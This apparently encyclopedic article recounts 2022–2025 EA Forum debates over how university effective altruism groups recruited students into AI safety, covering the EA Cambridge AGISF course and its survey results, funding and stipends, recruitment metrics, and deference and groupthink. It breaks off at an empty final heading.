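# Debates over AI safety recruitment in university effective altruism groups and the EA Cambridge model

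## University effective altruism groups and the EA Cambridge course

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited resources. Its members practise "cause prioritisation", comparing problems such as global poverty, factory farming and pandemics to decide which most deserves work or money. Many of them rank the risks of advanced AI near the top, often because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In 2022 and 2023, writers on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site, argued over how its university groups recruited students, especially into AI safety, the work of preventing catastrophes from advanced AI.

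Critics thought that organisers, the students and employees who run the groups, were too focused on recruitment numbers, spent too freely and passed on conclusions faster than newcomers could examine them. Organisers and funders answered that the problems were urgent and too few people were working on them. EA Cambridge, in the UK, became part of the debate because it created AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), a course on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Student groups elsewhere adopted the course, and some people proposed it as a substitute for much of what those groups did. EA Cambridge itself was seldom the main target of criticism.

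Funding explains much of the dispute's timing. In *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill contrasted the movement's early days, when about a dozen people worked in a basement office, with its position in May 2022. Two years earlier, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of EA and AI safety work, already had potential assets of $14 billion. Since then, Sam Bankman-Fried had made an estimated $24 billion from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and he intended to give nearly all of it away. MacAskill counted AI risk and community-building among the areas with too few organisations to absorb such sums. He also warned that visible extravagance, especially on campuses, would repel the morally serious people the movement wanted. FTX collapsed that November, and most of the money expected when the dispute began never came.

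Two days after MacAskill's post, Theo Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, described a surge of energy and resources in recruitment and argued that some student groups were driving away people the movement badly needed. Support for university groups did grow quickly. Rothman and Gledhill (2022), in *CEA Groups Q4 '21 & Q1 '22 update*, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups, piloted a programme with seven new university groups in autumn 2021, and that thirty joined the next spring. Joris, McCurdy and McKinnon (2023), in *Retrospective*, reported that 63 groups finished the autumn 2022 round and that 104 of their 112 organisers received a stipend.

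Open Philanthropy was expanding too. In March 2022, Claire Zabel wrote in *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* that many kinds of projects could let her team sharply increase its grants, but she worried about a bias towards projects with impressive numbers. Later that year, Open Philanthropy launched two fellowships for university organisers. By April 2024, it had recommended about $5.9 million to organisers of student groups. It listed Cambridge among the places it had supported.

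In *The recruitment opportunity*, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism made the case for recruiting students. They argued that people think hard about their priorities at university, and that most will never again consider so many possible careers. They cited an Open Philanthropy survey of 217 people whom it expected to do unusually valuable longtermist work. On average, respondents had first encountered EA or similar ideas at college age, and local groups appeared more often than anything else among the influences they rated highest. Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40 to 55% of the impact that respondents credited to groups of any kind. But Open Philanthropy surveyed only people it already thought promising, so the results cannot show how many other students encountered the same groups and left, which was Hawking's worry.

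### What a university group did

The main activity was the introductory fellowship, which was a reading course, not a paid post. *Starting an EA uni group is simple and effective* (2022), by the founder of the Georgia Tech group, described a common format in which three to five students and a facilitator had an hour's discussion each week for eight weeks, with one or two hours of weekly reading and exercises. The facilitator guided the conversation and cleared up misunderstandings, but did not need to be an expert. Curricula, application forms and discussion guides were freely available. An organiser with little time could advertise the course on campus and leave the teaching to EA Virtual Programs, which ran it online. Rothman and Gledhill reported CEA's estimate that about 1,000 people took part in an in-person introductory fellowship in the second half of 2021, and roughly 300 more started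 one online.

Alongside the course, the groups arranged one-to-one talks in which an organiser met a student to discuss EA or career plans. The Georgia Tech founder suggested meeting each participant for half an hour at least twice a semester. *One on ones*, a guide for organisers, advised them to offer introductory talks only if they could easily answer common questions, since an uncomfortable first meeting might put a newcomer off. Students could have many more one-to-ones at conferences. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, one student recalled having about thirty at a single conference, followed directly by a retreat.

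Some organisers thought retreats, where students went away together for a few days, were better than weekly meetings. Ashley Lin, who helped run the fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* that its whole reading list be fitted into one weekend. Lin thought an hour a week left no room for "late night life-changing conversations". Lin also acknowledged that the slower course gave students time between sessions to test the arguments on other people, and that a career change decided over three days might deserve suspicion.

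Organisers called this process a funnel, in which many people hear of an idea and successively fewer attend, commit and change career. Those who become strongly committed to the movement are called "highly engaged EAs" (HEAs), and the number of HEAs is a common measure of a group's success. In the Georgia Tech group's first nine months, 50 people took its introductory course, three of them pledged to give part of their income to charity, and about seven, by the founder's count, seriously planned careers on EA principles. The founder cautioned that not all seven would change careers because of the group. The next semester, the group taught the introductory course to another 50 students and the AI safety course developed by EA Cambridge to 33.

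### From a reading group to a course

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to talk about it. Nobody had settled whether newcomers needed technical knowledge of machine learning (ML), the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. Keen newcomers could not follow the discussion and did not come back. Experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas and learned little themselves, and attendance stayed low.

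Beginners elsewhere had the same problem. A few organisations had published reading guides by 2017, but many beginners never heard of them. The usual advice was to read through the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, or to talk to researchers. But the forum had no clear reading order for beginners, and researchers could not explain the basics to everyone who asked.

In November 2020 Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, discussed the reading group with Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge and offered to put together a structured curriculum. Ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world tested it between January and March 2021. Ngo led five of them through seven weeks of discussion, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger led the other five. The organisers chose group leaders so that they could teach later rounds. Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and in late May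 EA Cambridge opened applications for an online course. Erwan had expected about fifty applications, but more than 250 people applied, perhaps partly because so many were under lockdown.

The summer course began in mid-July with a talk by Ngo introducing machine learning to participants who lacked the background. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and met online for an hour and a half in groups of about five with a facilitator. Those studying AI governance, which concerns policy and institutions more than technical research, had their own readings for the last three weeks. Researchers gave talks between sessions. Participants could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own.

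Ngo's curriculum for the following round, in early 2022, opened with what AGI might be and when it might arrive, then turned to how AI systems could acquire goals that conflict with human ones and how that could end in catastrophe. Later weeks covered proposed remedies: training systems on human feedback, splitting hard tasks into pieces that people can check, studying the inner workings of neural networks, and governance. A participant from the first round noticed that the required readings on goals now assumed that an AGI would pursue large-scale goals of its own. The participant had believed this before the course but had learned from an earlier version that it was open to doubt. Ngo agreed that the question was important and swapped in a reading that addressed it.

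The reading group had failed because it mixed beginners and experts, so the organisers ranked participants by prior knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage. They divided the ranking into batches of fifteen and gave each batch three facilitators of similar standing. Participants entered their free hours in a shared form, and a program written by Thomas Woodside, who helped to run the course, searched for three meeting times that would split each batch into groups of five. The form handled time zones badly and did not work at all for participants in India. Some groups thrived, while a few lost almost all their members, which Erwan attributed partly to poor matching and too little vetting or training of facilitators.

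Most facilitators were not established researchers. The organisers classed eleven of the 28 as having the machine learning knowledge of a computer science undergraduate and thirteen as skilled but without a doctorate. Facilitators had a guide with prompts for each week and were offered an hour's training. For the early 2022 round, the organisers, writing as Cambridge EA, offered facilitators £800 each and asked that they already know at least half of the readings or concepts.

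The curriculum was public, and EA Cambridge offered anyone who wanted to run the course locally its teaching materials, how-to guides and a call. A group with no suitable facilitators could advertise the online version to its students. In spring 2022, nine university groups ran the technical course, including those at Cambridge and Georgia Tech. People outside universities also used the curriculum. Ninell, an organiser who received funding for a summer reading group in Berkeley, California, based the group on Ngo's curriculum and had to find help when people kept joining.

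Some people in the field doubted that the course was needed. They said serious candidates had always taught themselves from the original papers, and that doing so was perhaps a sign of a good researcher. The organisers found this plausible but replied that even very able people waste time looking for the right material, and that a field eventually needs more than the few people who teach themselves. Others feared that a course about AGI would inspire people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. The organisers took that risk seriously but replied that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety. This is some reassurance, though applicants to a safety course had an obvious reason to say so.

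### The 2021 results

EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants for the summer. About 120 of them (71%) attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, a high figure for a free online course. The 83 who filled in the feedback form rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 8.5 out of 10 on average. They rated the written exercises at 5.7, and many had skipped them because facilitators never brought them up. Participants were still confused about several ideas central to the readings at the end of the course.

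The most important figure for arguments about recruitment is respondents' likelihood of pursuing a career in AI safety, which averaged 57.5% before the course and 68% after it. The organisers reported this as a 10% average increase, meaning about ten percentage points. Participants gave both figures on the same form after the course. This was a sensible choice because applicants who want a place may exaggerate their interest in the career. Asking for both figures at once also means that each person gives them with the same idea of what AI safety work involves.

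Participants gave the "before" figure from memory, and people who have just spent seven weeks on a course may well remember themselves as having been less inclined towards its subject than they were. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how far similar people would have moved that summer by reading alone. About half the participants did not answer. If those 85 people had not moved at all, the average rise across the whole course would have been about five points, and less if some of them had lost interest. The survey supports the modest claim that people who stayed engaged enough to fill in a form, and who on average already leaned towards AI safety, believed that they now leaned further towards it. It measured intentions and could not show who later took up the work.

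When asked about the risk from future AI systems, 42% of respondents said they were more concerned than before, 49% said their concern had not changed, and 5% said they were less concerned. One participant, who had toyed with the idea of an AI safety career for five years, became sure it was the wrong choice. That is a useful result for someone choosing a career, though it would count as a loss if success were measured by the number of recruits.

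EA Cambridge modelled the seminar on the introductory fellowship, and both offered set readings, a small group, a facilitator who need not be an expert, and new friends who took the subject seriously. Participants said these friends were part of the course's value because they made the risks feel like a real concern rather than science fiction. The course covered only one cause but kept the fellowship's method, including anything in it that might lead students to adopt a group's opinions. Erwan was aware of this risk and wanted participants to develop their own views on which problems mattered most rather than defer to an EA consensus. He planned to tell later cohorts that AI safety would not be the best career for all of them. He also left open whether there should be a separate programme to weigh the arguments for and against the importance of AI safety, since AGISF mainly introduced the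 arguments in favour.

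## Recruitment targets and spending on students

By the end of 2021, some organisers thought their groups moved too slowly. Ashley Lin argued in *We need alternatives to Intro EA Fellowships* that eight weeks of short meetings could bore the students a group most wanted to keep, and wanted to fit the introductory course into a weekend. Lin had once stayed up all night reading 80,000 Hours, a careers advice site for people who want to do good, and thought that moving fast at the start had sustained the excitement. In Lin's view, students in a weekly course left each session full of plans but lost track of them during a week of coursework. Lin also thought a faster course would get people doing useful work sooner.

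Lin also proposed a three-week "sprint", meant mainly to identify the most promising students. Organisers would then pursue them with one-to-ones, invitation-only events and introductions to EA leaders. Many groups already grouped their most promising applicants under their best facilitator. But Lin knew that an application form and a half-hour interview told organisers little, and that a misjudged student could spend eight weeks in a weaker group, though a sprint would also miss some good people.

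In a weekly course, students who were not very interested, or who came to promote their own cause, tended to drop out. Lin thought this was often good because the discussion improved without them. Theo Hawking's "Bad omens", published in May 2022, was about what the movement lost when people dropped out or never came.

### The argument of "Bad omens"

Hawking started from a list of skills that EA leaders considered scarce. Government and policy expertise came first, followed by management and the ability to work out what matters most. Founding organisations and dealing with people one to one also ranked above technical expertise in AI. Yet EA jobs attracted far more applicants than they could take. Hawking suspected that groups were recruiting plenty of people while putting off those with the scarce skills.

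Hawking first explained that organisers can fairly easily tell whether someone is a highly engaged EA, but find it harder to judge the value of someone less involved. He asked whether one EA in government was worth more than a hundred civil servants who had seriously considered the ideas and would take a call from the movement. He did not know, but he thought a group could much more easily point to the one EA as evidence of success. MacAskill later made a similar point in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, saying that new AI safety researchers are easier to track than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions.

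Hawking made an exception for AI safety, where he thought one person doing the work was worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who merely found it important. This was a large concession, since many groups were steering students towards that work. But he added that a few AI safety researchers achieve far more than the rest, and that those few reason unusually well. A group that gave up careful thinkers to recruit more students might therefore lose the researchers who mattered most.

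Hawking then invoked Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. EA's strategists wanted a larger movement that also reasoned well and worked well together. Hawking thought a first- or second-year student would understand the goal more simply, as making other people enthusiastic and having more HEAs by the end of the year. Some group organisers had known about EA for only a few months. CEA's programme for new groups required at least one organiser to have spent 25 hours engaging with EA ideas. A CEA staff member replied that this was a minimum, that CEA screened applicants further, and that some excellent organisers had started after only an introductory course.

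Hawking described how recruitment drove sceptics away. Some organisers introduced EA by reading from scripts, and some recorded details of one-to-one conversations in a contact database without asking. One organiser told him that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

Hawking had known about EA for years before university. When his local group offered walks with a committee member who would talk about EA and give career advice, the offer reminded him of a student religious group, and he stayed away. A friend of his, already in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, liked the ideas but decided after one talk that she could not be only partly involved. Groups seldom hear about such losses, because people who leave don't have to explain why and organisers never meet those who stay away.

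To show how a group might choose between recruits, Hawking imagined two students at their first session. Alice has argued with communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and members of the alt-right, so she is used to hearing arguments she cannot answer on the spot. She suspends judgement and disputes some of the assumptions. The facilitators thank her without really answering, then build on the same assumptions for the rest of the session. Bob has little idea what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him. He partly wants the arguments to be true, because accepting them would bring him important work and a close group of friends. An organiser who needs more HEAs will prefer to spend the afternoon with Bob. Alice's session closely resembled one that a friend of Hawking's had attended, but Hawking gave no real example of a Bob.

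Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 50 students who agree quickly and 50 sceptics start a course, and the group keeps 50% of the quick agreers and 10% of the sceptics. That leaves 25 quick agreers and 5 sceptics, so the share of quick agreers rises from half the intake to 83% of the group. The organisers may well think the year a success because they have 30 committed members.

Hawking pointed out that if a method produces ten HEAs a year, and two of them can then use it to recruit others, it will soon account for most of the movement's growth. He expected new organisers to copy whatever had persuaded them. But the loss compounds only if the group's membership affects what happens to the next intake. In the invented example, another 50 quick agreers and 50 sceptics with the same retention rates would leave the group at 83% quick agreers. If a shortage of sceptical facilitators meant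 that the group kept only 6% of the next 50 sceptics, it would gain 3, and quick agreers would make up 89% of the new members. Hawking gave reasons to expect such a drift but had no measurements, and he called this part of his model speculative.

### Whether groups were chasing a number

James, of the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with Hawking's advice but doubted his diagnosis. He replied that most organisers had only a few hours a week for their group, were too overstretched to optimise any metric, and talked to people who already agreed because that was easier. He added that CEA's definition of an HEA was vague and that he had not met organisers who were trying very hard to produce more HEAs, though he asked to hear of any who were.

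Alice would be no better off if James were right, but the remedy would be different. Extra money and staff could help organisers who lack time talk to people like her, whereas it might only help organisers with a recruitment target pursue that target faster.

Dave Banerjee, who led Columbia's group for a year, later gave something close to the example James had asked for. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (August 2023), he recalled asking the five students in his introductory course which problem was most pressing. Two said AI safety, and he spent his time getting them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses. He did not follow up with the other three, who had chosen global health or climate change. He also ran a retreat and felt he had failed when he won nobody over, although he knew that winning people over was not supposed to be the goal. He mentioned no quota from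 a funder. He seems to have picked up the target from the culture around him, as Hawking's theory would predict, but official metrics seem to have played a smaller part than Hawking supposed.

Other organisers may have resisted it. Linch, another commenter on Hawking's post, had long disliked the HEA measure because it measured commitment but not competence. But Linch had recently talked to organisers at five selective US universities and found most of them well aware of this. They tended to judge their work by whether members did good research, found useful jobs or started promising projects. Linch admitted that the organisers might talk differently to other people.

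A commenter who had seen discussions of more than a hundred candidates for EA jobs and funding said that how a candidate thought usually mattered most. Another, drawing on about five cases, replied that the standard seemed lower for community builders, and that leaders judged them more on friendliness, productivity and familiarity with EA. If so, the people choosing new members had been held to a lower standard of thinking, the quality Hawking feared losing.

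At a freshers' fair in Cambridge, where student societies recruit, an affiliated stall devoted to a single problem happened to stand just beyond the EA stall, so the people running it could hear what passers-by said as they walked away from the EA stall. Jamie Bernardi, who had worked on community building in Cambridge since 2015 and later co-founded the AI safety training organisation BlueDot Impact, reported that they overheard about ten groups of three calling EA a cult. He guessed that 2,000 to 3,000 people had passed, so these thirty or so made up 1% to 1.5% of them.

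Bernardi then asked a few people outside the movement what was behind the criticism. They said that the many free books by long-standing members looked like doctrine, and that a person seemed to have to be either all in or out. He thought organisers had concentrated on HEAs and so had never worked out what to offer less committed people. He had also come to prefer work on single causes.

Another commenter doubted that the remarks of a few eighteen-year-olds should count for much, and thought better critics would be capable people who shared some of EA's goals but had decided against it after careful thought. The commenter also called the Alice and Bob example speculative, because it was just as easy to imagine a sharp sceptic who joins and an aimless believer who goes to another stall. Bernardi replied that not everyone at the fair was a first-year and that, as he remembered it, many of the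 people he heard about had already encountered EA. He added that more thoughtful students would hear the remarks too.

The anecdote is good evidence that students in Cambridge were calling EA a cult, but weak evidence of how many thought so, since most passers-by probably said nothing within earshot and many may never have looked at the EA stall. No one can tell whether the thirty would have made useful recruits.

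### Free dinners and flights

Free books also raised questions about spending. A month before Hawking's post, *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (Rosenfeld, 2022) had described two dangers in the new spending. Rosenfeld wrote it with input from several people, including Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge. He remembered meet-ups where everyone felt uneasy about expensive restaurants because the money could have gone to charity. By 2022, groups were paying for retreats, flights to conferences, and weekly restaurant dinners to encourage discussion. He thought most of these expenses were probably justified.

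Rosenfeld's first worry was that outsiders would see the spending as wasteful and self-serving. He had recently answered more complaints about money than objections to EA's ideas, and some of the complaints came from committed members. Newcomers were puzzled to hear that EA had more money than it could spend well while people were still dying of malaria. He feared that people who had joined because they cared about global health or animals would leave.

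The second worry was that money rewarded students for agreeing. Being an EA used to mean giving up money and some social standing, so those who stayed had usually thought hard about it. In 2022 a first-year student who started a longtermist group could get paid for it and fly to conferences around the world. Rosenfeld asked how much time such a student would spend looking for flaws in longtermism. He had met several organisers who were not convinced of it but went where the funding was. He thought the risk was greatest with longtermism because it was the best-funded part of EA, its philosophy was the most complex, and its projects gave the least feedback about whether they were working.

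In a comment on Rosenfeld's post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger said that when he first encountered EA, its reluctance to pay for retreats, student groups and dinners made him doubt that people took their ideals seriously. He thought the expected benefits justified the cost, and suspected that members were trying to look the way they thought an altruist should. Another commenter, Ben West, said that when he was hiring, more candidates asked why an important job did not pay well above the market rate than asked why it paid so much. Both experiences support the view that thrift repels some people too. But West's candidates were already considering a job in EA, and may have had little in common with a student deciding whether to come to a second meeting.

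Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, thought frugality had worked as a costly signal, because living on very little and giving the rest away is easier for sincere people than for pretenders. The signal stopped working once EA had money. Todd did not entirely regret this, because frugality had also driven out people with children or low incomes and made members feel guilty about sensible purchases. But the movement still needed a way to show that it was serious, and he suggested giving away 10% of one's income or focusing intensely on the most important problem. He admitted that it was difficult to find signals that were both hard to fake and easy to explain.

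Harvard's group paid all expenses for its spring retreat, and organisers afterwards asked participants how uncomfortable the spending made them on a scale from 1 to 10. The 18 people who answered gave an average of 3.1, and the most common answer was 1. Nobody suggested spending less next time, and several proposed improvements that would have cost more. One person answered 9 but praised the arrangements and said the retreat had made them much keener to join the community. An organiser thought this person had quite possibly read the scale backwards.

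The survey suggests that the spending did not bother most respondents. But students who objected to a free weekend may not have attended, as the organiser who reported the results acknowledged. The survey also does not address Rosenfeld's second worry, that generous treatment makes students more willing to agree, since students influenced in this way would be expected to respond positively.

### Opportunists and "judicious ambition"

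Rosenfeld worried mainly that money might distort the judgement of sincere people, while others worried about people who would feign interest in a cause to collect grants. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) recounts that in April 2022 a Forum user called CitizenTen described online talk of doing this. CitizenTen had heard of servers on the chat platform Discord where applicants discussed how to game the selection process. One scholarship programme offered $50,000 with no conditions. In the discussion that followed, CitizenTen conceded that the evidence was hearsay and that the problem was not yet common.

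Ben Kuhn argued the next month that grift was the biggest risk. Someone who cares only about money and influence can devote all their effort to getting them, and has an incentive to hide poor results. Honest colleagues find it unpleasant to work around such people and leave. One reader replied that saying the right things might win a first grant, but that funders would want results before giving more. But results in community building are hard to judge, and if funders rely on the number of recruits, an opportunist can meet that standard by recruiting people.

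MacAskill tried to unite these worries under the phrase "judicious ambition". He thought EA could fail by damaging its culture and funding harmful projects, or by being so cautious that it wasted the chance to do a great deal of good. The second failure would be harder to notice. He warned against extravagance, asked people not to talk flippantly about money, and thought most of the embarrassing cases so far had been avoidable mistakes. He favoured more independent funders and wanted criticism of popular views to be encouraged, to stop people from believing whatever attracted grants. He also pointed out that money was still hard to get, since the FTX Future Fund, the main new source, had rejected more than 95% of applications in its recent open call. A high rejection rate does not show that the fund could tell sincere applicants from those who were good at pretending.

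MacAskill argued for spending on outreach partly because of its past returns. He estimated that EA had raised more than $30 billion by spending about $200 million, a return of 150 to 1. Much of the $30 billion was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared when FTX collapsed, though MacAskill had thought the returns looked very good even without it. He had also praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Toyota Corolla, as an example of the restraint that prominent EAs should display. A billionaire gives up almost no comfort or influence by driving a cheap car, so it was a much weaker signal than living on rice and beans.

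### Organisers' pay and the return of the debate

With most of the FTX money gone, critics could still object to the stipends organisers received from CEA and Open Philanthropy. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee called his own pay "outrageous". Students who ran other clubs were unpaid, and he was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it learned how much he earned. The money had not made him take the role more seriously, and he doubted that it led others to do much more work, since most organisers he knew of came from wealthy families.

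He proposed paying only those who needed it. If Open Philanthropy's survey of departing organisers showed that pay had helped somewhat, it could cut the rate to around $15 an hour, a figure he admitted was arbitrary. If pay had made little difference, it should stop paying them. This was a reasonable test, though organisers who have just received a stipend have an interest in saying that it helped.

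The head of CEA's university groups team replied that Open Philanthropy was the main source of pay for organisers and ran its fellowship without CEA. CEA's stipends were smaller, and organisers now had to opt in rather than receiving them by default. CEA also held back part of each stipend until the end of term to check that organisers had met its requirements. It was considering ending stipends but was still collecting data on whether they helped. She sympathised with paying according to need but said that need was hard to track. Pay had allowed her to spend time on her own student group that would otherwise have gone to part-time jobs, and she had turned it down in her last semester, when she no longer needed it.

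Her experience is a good argument for paying some organisers, and it fits both Banerjee's proposal and CEA's policy. An opt-in stipend relies on students to judge their own need, which is easier to run than a means test but does little to stop someone who wants the money without needing it. Holding back part of the payment guards against organisers who do no work, but not against those who work hard at recruiting the wrong people.

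In December 2025 jenn reopened the wider question of what plentiful money does to a community built on trust. Employees of the AI company Anthropic, many of them familiar with EA, might soon be able to sell their shares and give away large sums. jenn thought the FTX collapse had cut off the 2022 debate before EA had answered the question, and that the problems had never gone away. One commenter saw no need for a big conversation yet, since the donors would probably choose charities themselves and might never send their money through the EA community. Another worried less about students feigning interest for a free trip than about organisations that depended on donors with a stake in AI companies. Such organisations might, for example, hesitate to support a pause in AI development for fear of losing their funding.

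## Deference and social pressure on AI risk

Besides money, deference and social pressure could make students agree too readily. A newcomer might accept that AI is the world's most pressing problem because well-informed people think so, or because agreeing is the easiest way to fit in. In *Deferring* (2022), the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defined deferring as adopting someone else's view in place of your own, or instead of taking the time to form one. He thought it was often sensible. Most people have to rely on doctors and lawyers, and someone who finds AI risk absurd may still do well to look into it because many clever people are worried.

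Deference causes more trouble when nobody acknowledges it. A student may forget that a belief came from a facilitator and repeat it as their own conclusion. Students may also agree because they want to be accepted. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that senior people may like to find that others have independently reached their views, because it suggests good judgement. This gives junior people a reason to present borrowed views as their own. An onlooker can hardly tell this from sensible deference, since the senior person may well know more.

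A group's agreement is weaker evidence when its members copy one another than when they judge independently. Suppose a claim about AI risk starts at even odds, and each judge is 1.5 times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Five independent endorsements raise them to about 7.6 to 1 (1.5⁵), a probability of 88%. If four of the five judges copy the first, a visitor still hears five people agree, but the odds stay at 1.5 to 1.

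Someone else may then come to believe because the visitor does. Neel Nanda, in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety*, called this an information cascade. He imagined working on something because Alice thinks it matters. Bob would have doubted Alice alone, but he joins them because he sees two people who agree. Charlie then sees three people who agree.

Copying someone else's judgement can be reasonable. If the first person to judge a claim were an expert whose endorsement was 4 to 1 evidence for it, a student whose own judgement was only 1.5 to 1 evidence would do better to trust the expert. But if a hundred students did this, the group would still have only the expert's 4 to 1 evidence. Students who agree just to please their friends add no evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true.

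### Banerjee's argument

In August 2023, Dave Banerjee argued in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that much of the agreement about AI safety in student groups had little value as evidence. He first described his own experience. Three months after getting involved with Columbia's group, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist community builders. People at the retreat kept raising ideas he knew nothing about, and he nodded and said they made sense. He knew he should not change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everyone told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he went home believing it.

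This is the mistake in the arithmetic above, if the people he met had learned their views from one another. Several months later, he reread criticisms of EA, including Hawking's, and concluded that he had been "duped". He also noticed that people had approved of him when he said he cared about AI safety, without asking why, but expected him to justify his doubts.

He began his general argument by noting that every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except those who were already committed to animal welfare or had a strong background in biology. He doubted that many had carefully compared the alternatives, and he worried that a community that stressed cause prioritisation did so little of it. It seemed to him that introductory courses, retreats and other members' approval explained much of the convergence. If he was right, the members' agreement is weak evidence that AI safety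 deserves priority. The group would also be badly placed to notice a mistake, because few members have examined the reasoning and those who doubt it tend to leave.

Banerjee gave a deliberately exaggerated account of how the introductory course produced this result. In his telling, the course began with effective charities and animals, moved on to extinction, longtermism and AI, and then set aside a week for participants' own opinions, in which the facilitator lectured anyone who disagreed. Students who accepted the later material stayed, while those who had liked the earlier weeks might wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them. He feared that almost everyone who became highly engaged through a college group would end up with views "strikingly similar" to those of the people who compiled the EA Handbook, the syllabus for the introductory course, and AGISF.

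He thought retreats were worse because they weakened people's defences against bad arguments. A newcomer in an unfamiliar place is reluctant to contradict the hosts. For five days they hear confident claims about a subject they do not know, and if they go to their room to read the counterarguments, they miss the conversations they came for. By the time they get home and can check the claims, they already believe them.

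### How well the premises hold

Two of the five students in Banerjee's course chose AI safety. Neither had a background in AI, and he took this as a sign that something had probably gone wrong. One commenter asked whether people also needed a background in climate science before prioritising climate change. Banerjee had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that mainstream causes start with more in their favour. The commenter replied that this was just deference to wider society, which had not chosen its priorities by a very reliable process either.

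The commenter was right that Banerjee set an uneven standard. A student who defers about climate change can rely on a large scientific literature produced outside any campus club, so it is reasonable for them to believe that the planet is warming. But that literature does not show that climate change matters more than malaria, and the student in Banerjee's course who chose climate change had probably not worked that out either. Cotton-Barratt recommended deferring in the early stages of learning an established subject, such as a branch of chemistry. He was less sure what to advise about cause prioritisation, which has no agreed measures of progress.

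Another commenter thought that two students in five choosing AI safety was not very strong evidence of groupthink. It would have been more useful to know whether those two could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard, but Banerjee did not report this. The other three took the same course and chose something else, which is not what one would expect from the "factories" he described. But he also worried about who stayed afterwards. If a group keeps only the two who chose AI safety, all its remaining members agree, even though the course persuaded fewer than half of its participants.

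Banerjee suspected that he had overestimated the influence of facilitators, and thought people mostly became highly engaged because their outlook was already close to EA's. This weakens the charge that groups pressed students into agreement, but it doesn't make the students' agreement much better evidence that the views are correct. People who join because they already lean towards a view will tend to agree on it whether or not it is right. A similar selection effect applies to experts. In a comment on Cotton-Barratt's post, a Forum user called Emrik observed that experts on existential risk have probably entered the field partly because of their beliefs. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to spend a career studying it.

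It is also unclear how widespread the convergence was. Banerjee knew Columbia best and had heard about other selective American universities from their organisers. In replies to the post, a former organiser elsewhere reported an almost identical experience, while the organiser of the group at Waterloo, in Canada, recognised none of it. That group ran no introductory course and helped students with practical projects, such as a cheap air purifier. People with strong feelings about a post are the most likely to comment on it, so the replies cannot show which kind of group was more common.

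Senior people seem to have agreed with each other less than students supposed. MacAskill wrote in the comments that core researchers were often much more uncertain than they appeared from outside, and that most of those at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford were quite sceptical of existential risk from AI. He had also felt social pressure over his own beliefs, and worried that he would hold very different ones around different people. If he was right about the researchers, students who thought they were deferring to experts were more confident than many of the experts were.

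The comments contain one clear case of someone agreeing to gain approval. A relatively new member of a university group had said that they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause, but when asked for their actual priority, they said mental health. They seemed hesitant to admit it because they expected others to judge them. The commenter was recalling a conversation from a few years earlier, and one case doesn't show how common the problem was.

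Others described the opposite experience. One commenter said that senior people in the San Francisco Bay Area had pressed them to explain their concern about AI and to answer counterarguments. In their experience, group leaders and other students accepted weak arguments that AI was dangerous, and asked for reasons only when somebody said something unusual. If so, newcomers would face the least scrutiny in the student groups where they spend most of their time.

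Banerjee acknowledged that none of this shows AI risk is unimportant. People can believe a true claim for poor reasons, and one commenter argued that AI should dominate EA if the case for it is strong enough. Judging whether it is strong enough requires examining the case, so it matters whether a group's members can do that.

### CEA's reply

Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at CEA, replied that her team shared many of Banerjee's concerns and had been working on them. In interviews, the team put several counterarguments to prospective organisers to check whether they understood the ideas they supported. She said the team most often declined to support a group because, roughly, its organisers agreed with EA's ideas without understanding the important arguments around them. In those cases, the team told the organisers to read more and encouraged them to apply again. It sometimes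 accepted people with gaps in their understanding, since students are still learning, but looked for those who knew where the gaps were.

This standard is sensible because it allows organisers to defer as long as they know they are doing it. McCurdy admitted that the screening sometimes let the wrong people through. It also applied only to organisers. A well-read organiser can still run a group where members learn that one answer is welcome, and the interviews would not reveal this.

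McCurdy defended retreats as a rare chance to think about big ideas and how to act on them. Meeting others who had changed their careers, she said, made it seem possible to do the same. She had found her own first retreats intense and had often felt she did not belong, but she thought they had been hugely valuable. She disagreed that retreats worked mainly by weakening people's judgement, though she wanted every attendee to have another community to go back to, where people could challenge the new ideas.

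The examples she valued can help someone who is already persuaded to act, but for someone still undecided, meeting a dozen people who have changed careers may take the place of an argument. One commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops used the same kind of intensity to open people to new ways of thinking. Many of its staff were convinced that preventing existential catastrophe was necessary, but the commenter had only heard them teach methods of reasoning, never seen them apply those methods to AI safety. An organiser could run a retreat the same way, though it would probably produce fewer recruits.

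### Two attempts to form a view

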